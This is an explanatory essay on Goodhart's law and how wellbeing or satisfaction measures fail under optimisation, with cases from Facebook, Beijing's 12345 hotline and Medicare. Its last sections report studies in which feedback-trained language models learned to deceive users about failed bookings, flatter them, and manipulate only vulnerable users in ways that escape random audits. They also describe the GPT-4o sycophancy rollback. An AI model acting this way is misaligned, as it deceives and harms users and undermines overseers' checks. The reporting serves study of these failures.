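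A draw among the teenagers who want a place would make some who are in trouble wait, and coaches might object to that. Their objection would be strong if there were good evidence that the programme helped these teenagers, or if there were places for everyone. Without such evidence, and with a budget that already excludes most applicants below a certain rating, a draw seems no less fair than the present cut-off. The ministry could also include some applicants with medium ratings in the draw, to find out whether they gain more from a coach than those above the cut-off. A trial confined to high-risk applicants could not show this.

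## What happens to a wellbeing measure when a system maximises it?

Even an honest and well-designed measure becomes less reliable when an office favours whatever scores highest on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 after central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting statistics that had a stable relationship with it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that in most cases the relationship broke down once the banks adopted the target. They expect AI to make the problem worse, because training a model usually means optimising a metric, which makes the metric a target by definition.

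The popular form of Goodhart's law does not explain why a measure fails or how much damage follows. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, and an office that corrects one may still be exposed to the others.

### Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses errors

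Suppose a benefits office estimates how much each of 10,000 applicants would gain from its help, and helps the 100 with the highest estimates. Each estimate combines the truth with a mistake:

measured gain = true gain + error.

For simplicity, this example assumes that true gains follow a bell curve with an average of 0, representing the typical applicant, and a standard deviation of 1. Errors follow the same curve and are independent of true gains, so measured gains have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The top 1% of a bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the middle, so the chosen applicants have an average measured gain of 2.67 × 1.41 = 3.77. Because true gains and errors contribute equally to the spread, half of that figure is error on average, and the office delivers an average true gain of 1.88.

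| Share of applicants helped | Average gain promised | Average gain delivered | Average gain if the office knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

The model's errors average zero across all applicants, so the model itself is unbiased. Selection introduces the bias, because applicants whose gains the model overestimates are more likely to rank near the top. Choosing by the estimates is still much better than choosing at random, which would produce an average gain of 0. Being more selective increases the actual gain per person, but it also widens the gap between predicted and actual gains. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental of the mechanisms, since it affects every inexact measure.

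An office can at least avoid overestimating the good it does. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend a Bayes estimate, which pulls each measurement towards the average, with noisier measurements pulled further. Here the office would halve every estimate. Its forecasts would then be right on average, but it would do no more good because it would still choose the same 100 people.

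The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one applicant has a measured gain of 3 with the usual error variance of 1, and another has a measured gain of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their corrected gains are 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 and 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6, so the second applicant now ranks higher. The office can make this correction only if it knows how noisy each estimate is and how true gains are distributed.

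### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship it relies on. Suppose clients see a caseworker between zero and three times a month, and those with more visits report more satisfaction. A model that fits a straight line to these records will recommend daily visits, which many people would find intrusive. The instrument can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Similarly, a life satisfaction scale that ends at 10 cannot record further improvement for someone who already answers 10.

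Causal failure occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure does not raise the goal. An agency might notice that people who attend community clubs are more satisfied with life, and adopt attendance as a wellbeing indicator. If healthy people both go out more and enjoy life more, health may explain the correlation. Making attendance a condition of benefits would then raise attendance without making anyone healthier. Demski and Garrabrant compare this mistake to carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

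A sound intervention can also weaken the measure. If the agency improved everyone's health instead, attendance and satisfaction would both rise, and the gain would be real. But the remaining differences in attendance would depend more on things like bus routes, so the agency could learn less from attendance about who was still struggling.

Adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. Thomas and Uminsky describe how English hospitals responded to emergency department waiting-time targets in the 2000s. Some cancelled operations to free staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so when surveyed. People could game a wellbeing target in similar ways, with or without falsifying answers. For example, a coaching organisation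 paid for each point of improvement in its clients' satisfaction could recruit people in the week after a break-up or redundancy, when many would soon feel better anyway.

Demski and Garrabrant expect the regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial mechanisms to appear roughly in that order as optimisation gets stronger. If they are right, a successful pilot is weak evidence that a full programme will be safe. A coaching organisation is unlikely to reorganise its recruitment for a six-month trial with a small bonus, but it may well do so when its whole income depends on the score.

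### When does maximising do harm?

In the selection example, the office's results were disappointing, but stricter selection never made them worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether this holds depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, one ten times the usual size practically never happens. If they are heavy-tailed, such errors are rare, but a large enough file will contain some.

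For example, an agency might have 10,000 clients in therapy and want to extend the courses that help most. True gains are spread evenly between 0 and 2 points of life satisfaction. The software records them correctly, except for 100 clients whose first interview is missing. It treats the missing answer as 0, so a client who now answers 7 appears to have gained 7 points. Suppose all 100 now answer above 2, and their true gains are typical. If the agency extends the 1,000 courses with the largest recorded gains, it picks these 100 and the 900 best of the others, and the average true gain is 1.82. If it extends only 100, it picks only the clients with missing interviews, and the average true gain is 1, the same as if it had chosen at random.

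El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for smoother distributions. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and let the required score rise without limit. If both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases fades very slowly. If the goal is bounded and the errors are exponential, which gives them a somewhat thicker tail, the goal improves and then levels off. If the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, whose tail is thicker still, the goal improves, then falls sharply and ends at the average it would have had without selection. If the goal itself has a thicker tail than the error, the measure remains excellent, because an extreme score is then more likely to reflect an extreme success.

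They offer a strict rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure correlates at 0.9 with the goal, nobody should use it to select a group smaller than about the top half of the candidates. If the correlation is 0.99, the limit is the top 14%.

In these results, the worst that happens is that the benefit of selection disappears. For maximisation to do worse than no selection, the error must depend on the goal, for instance by being largest where people are worst off. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify what can happen:

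| Outcome | As maximisation continues |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure loses its correlation with the goal among top scores, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls towards its minimum |

The 2025 paper's labels differ slightly from those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), who call a case strong whenever the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A case where the goal rises and then falls back to its average is therefore strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one.

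For bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that at high thresholds

average true gain ≈ (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c) × threshold,

where a is the variance of true gains, b is the variance of errors and c is the covariance between them. In the selection example, a and b are 1 and c is 0, which gives one half. The fraction is positive whenever the measure had a positive correlation with the goal to begin with. So if everything follows a bell curve, a measure that starts out useful may disappoint, but it does not become harmful.

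The way a measure's errors relate to the goal can matter as much as their size. In one example of a strong effect, the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest tend to occur where the goal is lowest, so raising the required score selects worse cases. The decline is faster when the tail is thinner, even though huge errors are then rarer. Doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter with a tail exponent of 3, and to a sixteenth with an exponent of 5.

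### Which case is a 0 to 10 scale?

None of these theorems fits a life satisfaction score exactly, because they let the threshold rise as far as the measure allows, and this scale stops at 10. No single answer can be wrong by more than 10 points, so the errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But the imaginary benefits office expected its programmes to raise scores by only 0.09 to 0.36 points. An error of 7 points is far larger than that, so a few bad records could do the same damage as a heavy tail over the range that matters to the office.

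If an office checks its data, averages several honest answers and uses them only to choose among clients, a bell curve is probably a fair approximation. The outcome should then be benign at first, and weak once so many clients have reached the top of the scale that the score no longer distinguishes them.

A life can go very badly even if the scale used to measure it is limited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if a measure has no long upper tail, a very large overestimate must come from a case in which the goal is very low. For example, a client might answer 8 when she is about to lose her home to a debt she does not know about. The danger then depends mostly on how many very bad outcomes receive good scores. They call this part of their argument speculative because the errors and the goal would no longer be independent.

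Choosing people by their answers to a wellbeing question seems to carry a different risk from changing those answers. An office that ranks its present clients will find only as many people with high scores and terrible lives as already exist among them. A system that tries new ways to produce a 10 could create more of them, if some of its available actions raise the score while making people's lives worse.

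In a simple simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommended content to a user whose tastes drifted towards whatever they had already seen, and its designers underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best available version would have scored 56,539 on actual satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the simulation as an illustration and do not claim that it shows how often real systems fail this way.

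### Experiments with learning systems

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often such reversals happen in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding its actions. They built small artificial worlds, including grids to cross and cliffs to avoid, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it to varying degrees. They then trained the software on each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward fell below its earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

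That percentage describes the worlds Karwowski and colleagues chose to sample, so it is not the chance that a benefits office will go wrong. Their explanation is more general. At first, improving the proxy usually improves the true reward as well. Eventually the software can go no further in that direction, and the only way to raise the proxy may be one that lowers the true reward. They therefore propose stopping the training early, and prove that their method avoids this decline. The method requires designers to know roughly how far the proxy could be from the true reward, which is hard to estimate for wellbeing.

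Research on language models found the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained models to score highly with a second model that imitated a "gold standard" reward. According to Karwowski and colleagues, performance by the gold standard rose and then fell, though less steeply when the second model was larger or had more training data. The 2022 paper did not expect its models to manipulate the second model deliberately, because they were not capable enough, and warned that its curves might not hold for systems that could. Models have since become far more capable, so the curves are a poor guide to what current systems will do.

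As a safeguard, designers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but this may not be enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that, if the reward is heavy-tailed, there is always some behaviour that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward with only a small penalty while achieving little of the true goal.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook gave wellbeing as a reason for changing what its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts users scroll through, was designed to maximise. Facebook sells its users' attention to advertisers, so the case is only partly comparable to a public service, but leaked documents reveal an unusual amount about it.

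A month earlier, the company's researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had argued in *Hard Questions* that the effect of social media depends on how people use it. In one experiment, students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those assigned to post or chat with friends there. A study by Burke and Robert Kraut found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported less loneliness and depression, and more social support. The benefits were greater when the exchanges were with close friends, and broadcasting updates alone was not enough to produce them.

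Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to aim for more meaningful social interactions instead of relevant content. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) explained that the News Feed would prioritise posts that started conversations. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) used public statements to piece together the system. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, and a model predicted which posts would lead to meaningful interactions.

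*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that the internal documents describe a much cruder measure. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30, with further adjustments for how the people were connected. Before those adjustments, four significant comments outweighed 100 likes, whether the comments were condolences or insults. The research had found benefits in personal exchanges between friends, but Facebook was now rewarding posts that provoked people to write.

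Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, although they spent less time there. Stray, writing before the leak, took a 5% fall in time spent as evidence that a large company would accept less engagement for a social purpose. The leaked documents weaken that interpretation, because Facebook was accepting less time spent to protect other kinds of engagement, such as comments.

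Some of the results were good. One memo found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse. Researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the system rewarded divisive material. One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

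Political parties adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement. This added an adversarial failure to the causal one. Comments had been a sign of friendship in some of the research, but publishers and politicians learned to produce them by other means.

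The role of the "angry" emoji is less clear. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* revealed that Facebook's ranking had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. One employee had warned that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the extra weight boosted posts people loved much more than posts that angered them. Facebook later cut the value of "angry" to zero.

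Facebook disputed the broader conclusions. Lars Backstrom, the executive in charge of ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with it. A spokesman said that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of selective quotation and argued that a company can reject a researcher's proposal because its drawbacks are too great. He also wrote that research on social media and wellbeing was far from settled, which is a fair point but also weakens the company's original case for the change.

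Outside researchers also question the size of the effect. Petersen and Bor (2021), in *Actually, Facebook isn't making people angrier*, reject the idea that social media turns peaceful people into trolls. Nieman Lab reported in 2019 that angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages after the change, but accepted that divisive stories might have spread anyway. The leaked documents are good evidence that the measure stopped tracking meaningful interaction in news and politics, but they do not establish that users' lives got worse, because Facebook published no before-and-after figures on wellbeing. Stray found no public evaluation, not even of how much meaningful interaction had increased.

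In the spring of 2020, Facebook stopped using predicted reshares to boost civic and health posts, after tests found that the change reduced false content. When staff proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, a measure that Facebook had introduced for the sake of wellbeing and that had become a reason to reject a proposed fix.

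YouTube's experience suggests that a temporary fall in a target need not be a reason to abandon a change. Stray describes how YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos even though viewing time fell by half a percent within three weeks. After three months, viewing time had risen above its earlier level. In August 2021, almost a year and a half after Zuckerberg's refusal, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

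## How are people's reports of their own wellbeing manipulated?

A wellbeing score can rise because people's lives improve or because people change what they say about their lives. Changing what people say is often easier. Officials who are evaluated on the score can do it, as can the respondents themselves, the agency that writes the questionnaire and software that learns from ratings. Some do it deliberately, but others may do it unintentionally.

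### Help or coaching

Coaching an answer means getting a better answer without making the person better off. A caseworker might ask a client for a good mark, ring her at a cheerful moment, or mention that a bad mark could cost him his job. Suppose that an hour of real help raises an office's score by 1 point and an hour of coaching raises it by k points. If the office has E hours and spends c of them on coaching, its score rises by

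(E − c) + k × c = E + (k − 1) × c.

An office that cares only about its score does no coaching when k is below 1, because each hour spent coaching instead of helping clients lowers the score. When k is above 1, it spends all its time coaching. With 100 hours and a k of 3, its score rises by 300 points instead of 100, but its clients get no help.

Few real offices are so single-minded, because most staff care about their clients and cheats can lose their jobs. Real help also brings smaller gains once an office has fixed the worst problems. Suppose the first ten hours of help add 5 points, the next ten add 4, and further blocks of ten add 3, 2 and 1, while every ten hours of coaching add 2.5. An office with 50 hours then gets its highest score by spending 30 on help and 20 on coaching. Its score rises by 17 points, of which 12 are real, but an outsider who sees only the total cannot work out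 the split. Such an office starts with real help and turns to coaching when the easy repairs run out, so its early gains deserve more trust than its later ones.

### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing gives its local officials a very similar incentive. Residents call the 12345 hotline or write online about anything from rubbish to unpaid wages, and staff or software send each case to the responsible authority. Since a 2019 reform, the city has ranked its townships and street offices by how callers judge the result. *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness* (Zhang, Zhai and Li, 2023) explains that the hotline centre phones a random sample of callers each month and asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the government responded, whether it resolved the issue, and whether the caller is satisfied with the response. The average gives each of 333 local authorities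 a score out of 100.

These answers are about a service rather than life satisfaction, and officials, not an algorithm, respond to the target. But the officials' careers depend on answers from the people they deal with.

Officials in Beijing are under intense pressure to rank well. Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer report in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* that the city's party secretary names the ten best and ten worst authorities every month. One street's party secretary had to explain a low rank in six separate interviews within a week. Officials complained that their scores were only decimal points apart from their rivals'.

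Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues also follow one complaint. A man they call Mr Wang reported rubbish dumped at a factory gate, and the town accepted the case within ten minutes. Local staff inspected the site the next day and cleared it. They then phoned Mr Wang, who said he was satisfied and, five seconds later, that he was very satisfied. The town uploaded the recording as proof. The hotline centre rang him with its own scripted questions only after that. Mr Wang seems to have had good reason to be pleased, but a caller in his position first gives a recorded verdict to the people being assessed, and may find it awkward to give the centre a different one.

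Official figures for satisfaction among callers to Beijing's 12345 hotline have risen from 65% at the start of the reform to 97% in 2024 (Beijing Municipal Government, *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released*, 2025). The city's data bureau reports 97.7% for 2025 (北京市政务服务和数据管理局, *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告*, 2026). The resolution rate has risen from 53% to 97.3%. Both measures come from the same callers in the same phone call, so the resolution rate is not an independent check on satisfaction. A caller who wants to be polite, or who fears trouble, can answer yes to both questions.

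#### Evidence that the service improved

The best evidence of real improvement comes from Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*. Before the reform, a resident reported a blocked storm drain for two weeks while the city bureau and the local office each said it was the other's job. Somebody cleared it only after she complained on social media. Under the new system, software assigns a lead authority, and every body involved in a case shares the blame if it runs late. A street office director could therefore show an overdue case on the screen at a district meeting and confront the bureau chief who was holding it up. Li and colleagues report that the average time to resolve a case fell from over 20 days to fewer than five. The share of multi-agency cases that departments resolved together rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022.

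Some officials also began to prevent complaints by looking for problems early. One district sent teams out in June to look for dripping air conditioners before the summer calls began. The city has chosen frequent problems, such as broken street lamps, for joint projects across departments, and working street lamps benefit residents regardless of what anyone says on the phone.

These figures are less vulnerable to coaching than satisfaction is, but officials still have some control over them. A seven-day deadline gives officials a reason to close a case with a quick fix. Li and colleagues, who had privileged access to the system they describe, warn of this but don't measure how common it is. They put the resolution rate at 97% by the end of 2022, higher than the official figure of 96.7% for the whole of 2024, perhaps because they used a different period or definition.

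Other studies show that officials respond to the rankings. *"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares authorities just inside and just outside the published lists. Those on the shame roll improved more the following month, and those on the honour list improved less. Authorities on either side of a cut-off had nearly equal scores, so recovery from a bad month does not easily explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that low-ranked authorities tended to improve and high-ranked ones to slip, though some of this movement could be chance. Both studies measure improvement by callers' answers, so an official who repaired more drains would look the same as one who pleaded with more callers.

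The type of effort may depend on an official's rank. 赵 and 孟 (2021), in *官员晋升激励会影响政府回应性么*, analysed more than 1.7 million calls and 281,000 follow-up records from 2018 to see how the hope of promotion affects local leaders. Township governments tended to give procedural responses, while district governments tended to give substantive ones. Townships have less money and authority, so a prompt phone call is often the most they can offer.

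#### Evidence of pressure on callers

Direct evidence that Beijing's officials press callers for good ratings is lacking, but Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues describe an opportunity to do so. Local staff normally receive a caller's surname and number, and can find out more if they wish. When a complaint accuses local officials, the centre may withhold the caller's details to prevent reprisals, which researchers have often reported in China's older petition system. The 42 people interviewed for the study all worked for the government or the party, and any who had pressed callers would have had little reason to say so.

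Elsewhere in China, officials have coached people's answers to satisfaction surveys. Residents of one city received text messages asking them to say "very satisfied" if a surveyor rang. Villagers got a sheet with 11 survey questions and the answers officials wanted. In another place, the policing and justice authorities offered 100 to 300 yuan to anyone who recorded themselves answering "satisfied" and "safe", and six officials faced punishment. These surveys were separate from Beijing's hotline, but the officials had a similar motive.

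Hotline rankings outside Beijing also reward coaching. *莫让“满意率”成基层考核紧箍咒* (柳, 2024), a newspaper commentary on hotlines in western China, describes a ranking in which nearly 80% of townships have full marks. A single unhappy caller can send a township to the bottom, where its leaders must account for themselves in front of their peers. Some callers want things no township can provide, such as the one who asked for a new university entrance exam because a child had done badly in the last one. Others have a real grievance, such as a decaying sewer that the township has no money to replace. 柳 warns that officials in this position may fob people off, beg for good ratings or falsify the data.

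When nearly all callers are satisfied, a township's rank depends heavily on luck. Suppose every township satisfies 97% of its callers and the hotline phones back 30 people from each. The chance that all 30 are satisfied is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. About two in five townships would therefore get full marks and rank above the rest, although all were equally good. An official who understands this has a strong reason to get every caller to say they were satisfied.

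#### Can the figures separate help from coaching?

The official figures cannot show whether satisfaction rose from 65% to 97.7% because service improved, because callers were coached, or both, since the reports don't compare callers' answers with independent inspections of repairs. Shorter waits and more cooperation between departments make it likely that a good part of the rise is real. The last few points are more doubtful, because a rate this close to 100% leaves little room for callers whose requests nobody could grant. Even those callers may give sincere good ratings, since an honest explanation has some value to them. Zhang and colleagues point out that people may be satisfied with an authority that tried and failed.

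Complaint counts are also inconclusive. In 2025 the hotline received 25.8 million requests, 6.6% more than the year before, but much of the growth came from disputes with online platforms. Complaints about hot-weather problems with water and electricity fell by 10.4%, and those about flooding and building repairs in the rainy season fell by 15.8%. Better maintenance or milder weather may explain these falls. Officials also have a reason to discourage calls, because a daily report to the city's leaders lists the ten authorities that attract the most.

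In 2024, Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024) announced a trial of a robot that phones residents and collects their answers on response, resolution and satisfaction. The robot cannot plead with residents for good ratings, but local officials can still phone them first. It gathers ratings and, according to the city, does not decide how officials treat a case. *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness* (Wang, 2024) quotes the head of the data bureau as crediting the reform with greater happiness, but the evidence offered is the resolution rate.

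China's central government has recognised part of the problem. In guidance for hotlines nationwide, the General Office of the State Council (国务院办公厅, 2025) told local governments not to set unrealistic targets or focus too narrowly on rankings. The guidance also encourages them to explore automated follow-up calls.

### Hospitals paid partly on patients' ratings

A service can also earn a better rating by giving people something they want that may harm them later. During the country's epidemic of opioid addiction, American doctors feared that this was happening with painkillers. Since October 2012, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled Americans, has linked part of hospitals' pay to a score that includes patients' ratings. By the 2017 financial year, it was withholding 2% of basic payments and redistributing the money according to this score, a quarter of which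 came from patients' ratings. The questionnaire asked how often the staff had controlled the patient's pain and how often they had done everything they could to help with it. Medicare forbids hospitals to ask patients for high ratings, but a hospital could try to earn them by giving patients stronger drugs.

The direct incentive was small. Pain was one of eight parts of the patient rating, so it determined about 2% × 25% × ⅛, or 0.06%, of a hospital's basic payments. For a hospital receiving $100 million in basic payments, that is about $60,000. Managers could still put far more pressure on individual doctors, for instance by linking their salaries to ratings. Zgierska, Rabago and Miller surveyed 155 doctors for *Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (2014), and nearly half thought the pursuit of better scores led to inappropriate care, including needless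 opioids and antibiotics. Doctors who resent ratings may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate that share.

Studies of prescribing give a mixed picture:

- Among nearly 20,000 adults with conditions such as back pain and arthritis, Sites and colleagues found that moderate and heavy users of opioids were more likely than non-users to be highly satisfied with their care (*Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions*, 2018).
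- Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016), in *Hospital Prescribing of Opioids to Medicare Beneficiaries*, found that hospitals whose patients more often left with a new opioid prescription had slightly better ratings for pain control.
- In emergency departments, Schwartz and colleagues looked at more than 4,700 patients who had returned a survey and found no link between receiving painkillers and satisfaction (*Lack of Association Between Press Ganey Emergency Department Patient Satisfaction Scores and Emergency Department Administration of Analgesic Medications*, 2014).

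None of these results shows that the payment scheme changed what doctors prescribed. A patient who takes opioids for years may be satisfied because she has a doctor she trusts. Opioid prescribing in the United States peaked at about the time the scheme began and then declined. This counts against a large effect, though new guidelines and police action were pushing prescribing down at the same time.

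Medicare's administrators dropped the pain questions from the payment formula starting with the 2018 financial year. They said they knew of no scientific study linking the questions to prescribing, but wanted to remove any pressure doctors might feel. They replaced the questions with others about how well staff had talked to patients about pain, then withdrew those too, for patients discharged from October 2019. The change also meant that hospitals no longer lost marks for neglecting people in pain. Even if the doctors' fears were right, checking for false answers would not have found the problem, because the drugs did relieve patients' pain and the patients reported this truthfully.

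### When respondents know what an answer is worth

Survey respondents have their own reasons to misreport their wellbeing. In *Happiness and Public Choice* (2010), Frey and Stutzer, two economists who helped to establish happiness research, argue that governments should not try to maximise reported happiness. They expect that once the figures guide policy, governments will manipulate them and citizens will answer strategically. They also object that maximisation reduces citizens to "metric stations", which supply data to the state but have no say in how it is used.

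Strategic answering is a minor worry for a national survey. One person among 10,000 can move the average by at most 0.001 points, so lying is hardly worthwhile unless a large group organises it. It is a much greater worry for the imaginary benefits office, where an applicant who would honestly say 6 might say 2 to leave more room for improvement. When she is asked again a year later, a high score would make the therapy look effective and help the next applicant, while a low one might persuade the office to extend her own course. She could have reason to understate her wellbeing both times, or to understate it first and exaggerate it later, which would make the therapy look more effective than it was.

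There is no such office to study, so the nearest evidence comes from poverty scores. In Colombia, surveyors recorded each household's housing, schooling and possessions, and a formula turned these into a score from 0 to 100. Families at or below a threshold, 47 in most places, qualified for programmes such as subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores over several years. At first, similar numbers of families scored just above and just below the threshold. After the government released the formula to local officials, the number of families dropped sharply exactly at the threshold, with too many just poor enough to qualify.

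Families gained from these scores, but the timing suggests that officials were responsible for the manipulation. The drop appeared when officials learned the formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were closely contested. Local politicians had apparently found a way to give voters health insurance at the national government's expense. If a benefits office relied on its own staff to record life satisfaction scores, they would face the same temptation, and false scores would be harder to catch because an inspector can check whether a house has a dirt floor but can't check whether someone's life satisfaction is really 3 out of 10.

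*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested how people respond to a scoring formula. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers paid them to change particular habits, such as the number of calls they made, and so learned which were easy to change. They then offered rewards to people whose phone use matched a certain profile, such as that of a high earner. When participants knew the formula, they adjusted their behaviour to fit it. A formula that allowed for how hard each habit was to change classified them more accurately than one built in the usual way.

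A benefits office that used that method would give little weight to a person's own rating of their life satisfaction, because anyone can say 2 instead of 6 with no effort or expense, whereas making extra calls takes time and money. The office would end up relying on rent arrears, medical records and other evidence that is harder to fake.

People can report strategically without lying. A local official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that callers in Beijing have learned to phrase their complaints so that the system marks them as urgent. A woman who mentions the fire risk from an illegal building before her lost sunlight may be telling the whole truth in the most useful order. But people who know how the system works will get faster service than others with the same problem.

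### Question order and the interviewer's voice

The order of survey questions can change people's reported wellbeing, even when no one means to deceive. *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton, 2012) used Gallup's daily interviews with about 1,000 Americans, who rated their lives on an imaginary ladder from 0 to 10. For a time, a randomly chosen group answered questions about politics first. They rated their lives about 0.6 points lower than people who were not asked about politics first, presumably because thinking about the state of the country had worsened their mood. Gallup later inserted a question about personal life between the two topics, and most of the difference disappeared.

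An effect of 0.6 points is larger than both the 0.46 for losing a job and the 0.36 that the imaginary office expected from therapy. If that office moved its life satisfaction question from after a page of questions about debt to the top of the form, it could report a large success without having helped anybody. An unscrupulous manager might do this deliberately, but an honest manager who only wanted a friendlier form would get the same result and might believe that people's lives had improved.

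How a survey is conducted also affects people's answers. Pew Research Center (2015), in *From Telephone to the Web*, randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its American panel to answer the same questions by phone or online. On the phone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, against 44% online. For social life, the figures were 43% and 29%. People probably describe their lives as happier when they are talking to someone, though the experiment doesn't show which answer is nearer the truth.

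Like other lasting errors, these differences matter mainly when an agency changes its method or when two offices use different ones. Beijing's switch from human callers to a robot is one such change. If people are franker with the robot, satisfaction will appear to fall, and a township where the robot makes the calls will rank below an equally good one where humans still do. The city could measure the difference by randomly assigning residents to a robot or a human caller, as Pew did.

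### Software that learns to please

A system trained on people's ratings can learn to raise them through manipulation without being told to. Companies train language models partly on feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this training makes well-rated kinds of answer more likely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training could lead to manipulation. They had a language model talk to simulated users, had another model supply the users' ratings, and trained the first model on the conversations that scored best and worst. After several rounds, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. A model acting as a therapist encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted to hear that the habits were harmless.

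When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them from what they had said about themselves, and it manipulated them while treating the others properly. Maximising ratings would be expected to produce this behaviour, because manipulating everyone would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%. The targeting also makes the manipulation hard to find, since an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

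These experiments used simulated users and a model that was small by today's standards, so they show what feedback training can produce, not how often it does. A milder form of the problem soon reached real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

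OpenAI's account also shows how a rating can override other evidence. Before the release, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model had done well in automated tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for flattery, so it trusted these results and released the model. An agency with a rising satisfaction score and a few uneasy caseworkers could easily make the same choice.

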